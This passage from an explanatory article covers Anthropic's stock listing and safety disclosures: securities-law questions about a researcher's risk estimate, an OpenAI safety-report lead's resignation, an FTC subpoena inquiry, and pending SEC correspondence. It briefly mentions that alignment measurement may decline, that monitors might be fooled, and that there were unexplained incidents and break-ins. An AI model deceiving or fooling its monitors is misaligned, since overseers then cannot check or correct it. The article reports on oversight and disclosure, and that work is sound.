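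The gap between Hubinger's estimate and the prospectus probably doesn't make the filing legally misleading. Anthropic gave no lower number, and its statement that some staff are concerned is true. Courts also consider what investors could already read elsewhere, and newspapers had reported Hubinger's view seven weeks before the S-1. By speaking publicly, he may even have protected Anthropic from a claim that it hid his opinion. The company would be in a much worse position if he had written the same thing in a private memo while the prospectus called the danger remote.

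His statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a harder case, because it describes the company's work rather than the odds of a future event. Anthropic would have been in trouble if it had claimed in its prospectus to have such a plan. It instead warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline.

OpenAI may face the same problem when it goes public. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. "Broken" is too vague to prove a filing false, and OpenAI's draft S-1 is still confidential. But Robinson knows how staff produced the reports. If he said that a particular test never took place, and OpenAI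 had claimed in its prospectus that it did, investors would have a far stronger case than they could base on any estimate of extinction risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A regulator can demand documents that a lab has chosen not to publish. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. The FTC asked for material on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later in October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios (October 2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

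The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It doesn't have to show that an investor lost money, so it could act on a misleading safety claim that had no effect on the share price. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models.

The public may not learn much from the FTC's inquiry, because the agency normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case or reaches a settlement. The inquiry could also make labs more guarded. A lab that makes detailed claims about its safeguards gives the agency more statements to check, and employees who expect investigators to read their messages may write less down. But a lab has little to gain by hiding its incident reports from anyone else once it knows the FTC has them.

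### Whether a listing brings more information

The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that outsiders would learn much more about Anthropic once it was listed. He expects many people to ask the company questions and the company to answer them, partly because the law requires it to and partly to earn investors' trust.

Investors, however, mainly ask about things that affect the share price. They will press Anthropic on its computing contracts every quarter, but perhaps not on whether its monitors can be fooled. Lawyers also write filings to limit liability. Mowshowitz similarly complained that the S-1 treated alignment as a routine problem.

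Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's contracts, voting rules and cash comes from the S-1, and all of it bears on whether the company could afford a pause. Two of the November amendments also contained safety findings about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But the company's posts from August and September are far more informative about how its models behave than press accounts of the prospectus. So far, Anthropic has published the lawyers' language in addition to its safety findings rather than in place of them.

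By December 5, Anthropic had been listed for only 16 days and was still in the quiet period. Its main safety disclosure in that time was the training delay of November 30, which it announced to everyone at once, as Regulation FD requires for important news. The shares rose, but Anthropic was announcing a precaution, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would treat a frank report of failure. The first risk report it publishes as a listed company will be a better test, especially if Anthropic has errors like those of August to admit.

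Some evidence about the lawyers' influence may be available sooner. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so its letters about Anthropic's S-1 could appear from mid-December. They would show whether officials asked Anthropic to say more about the break-ins, and which warnings it rewrote in response.
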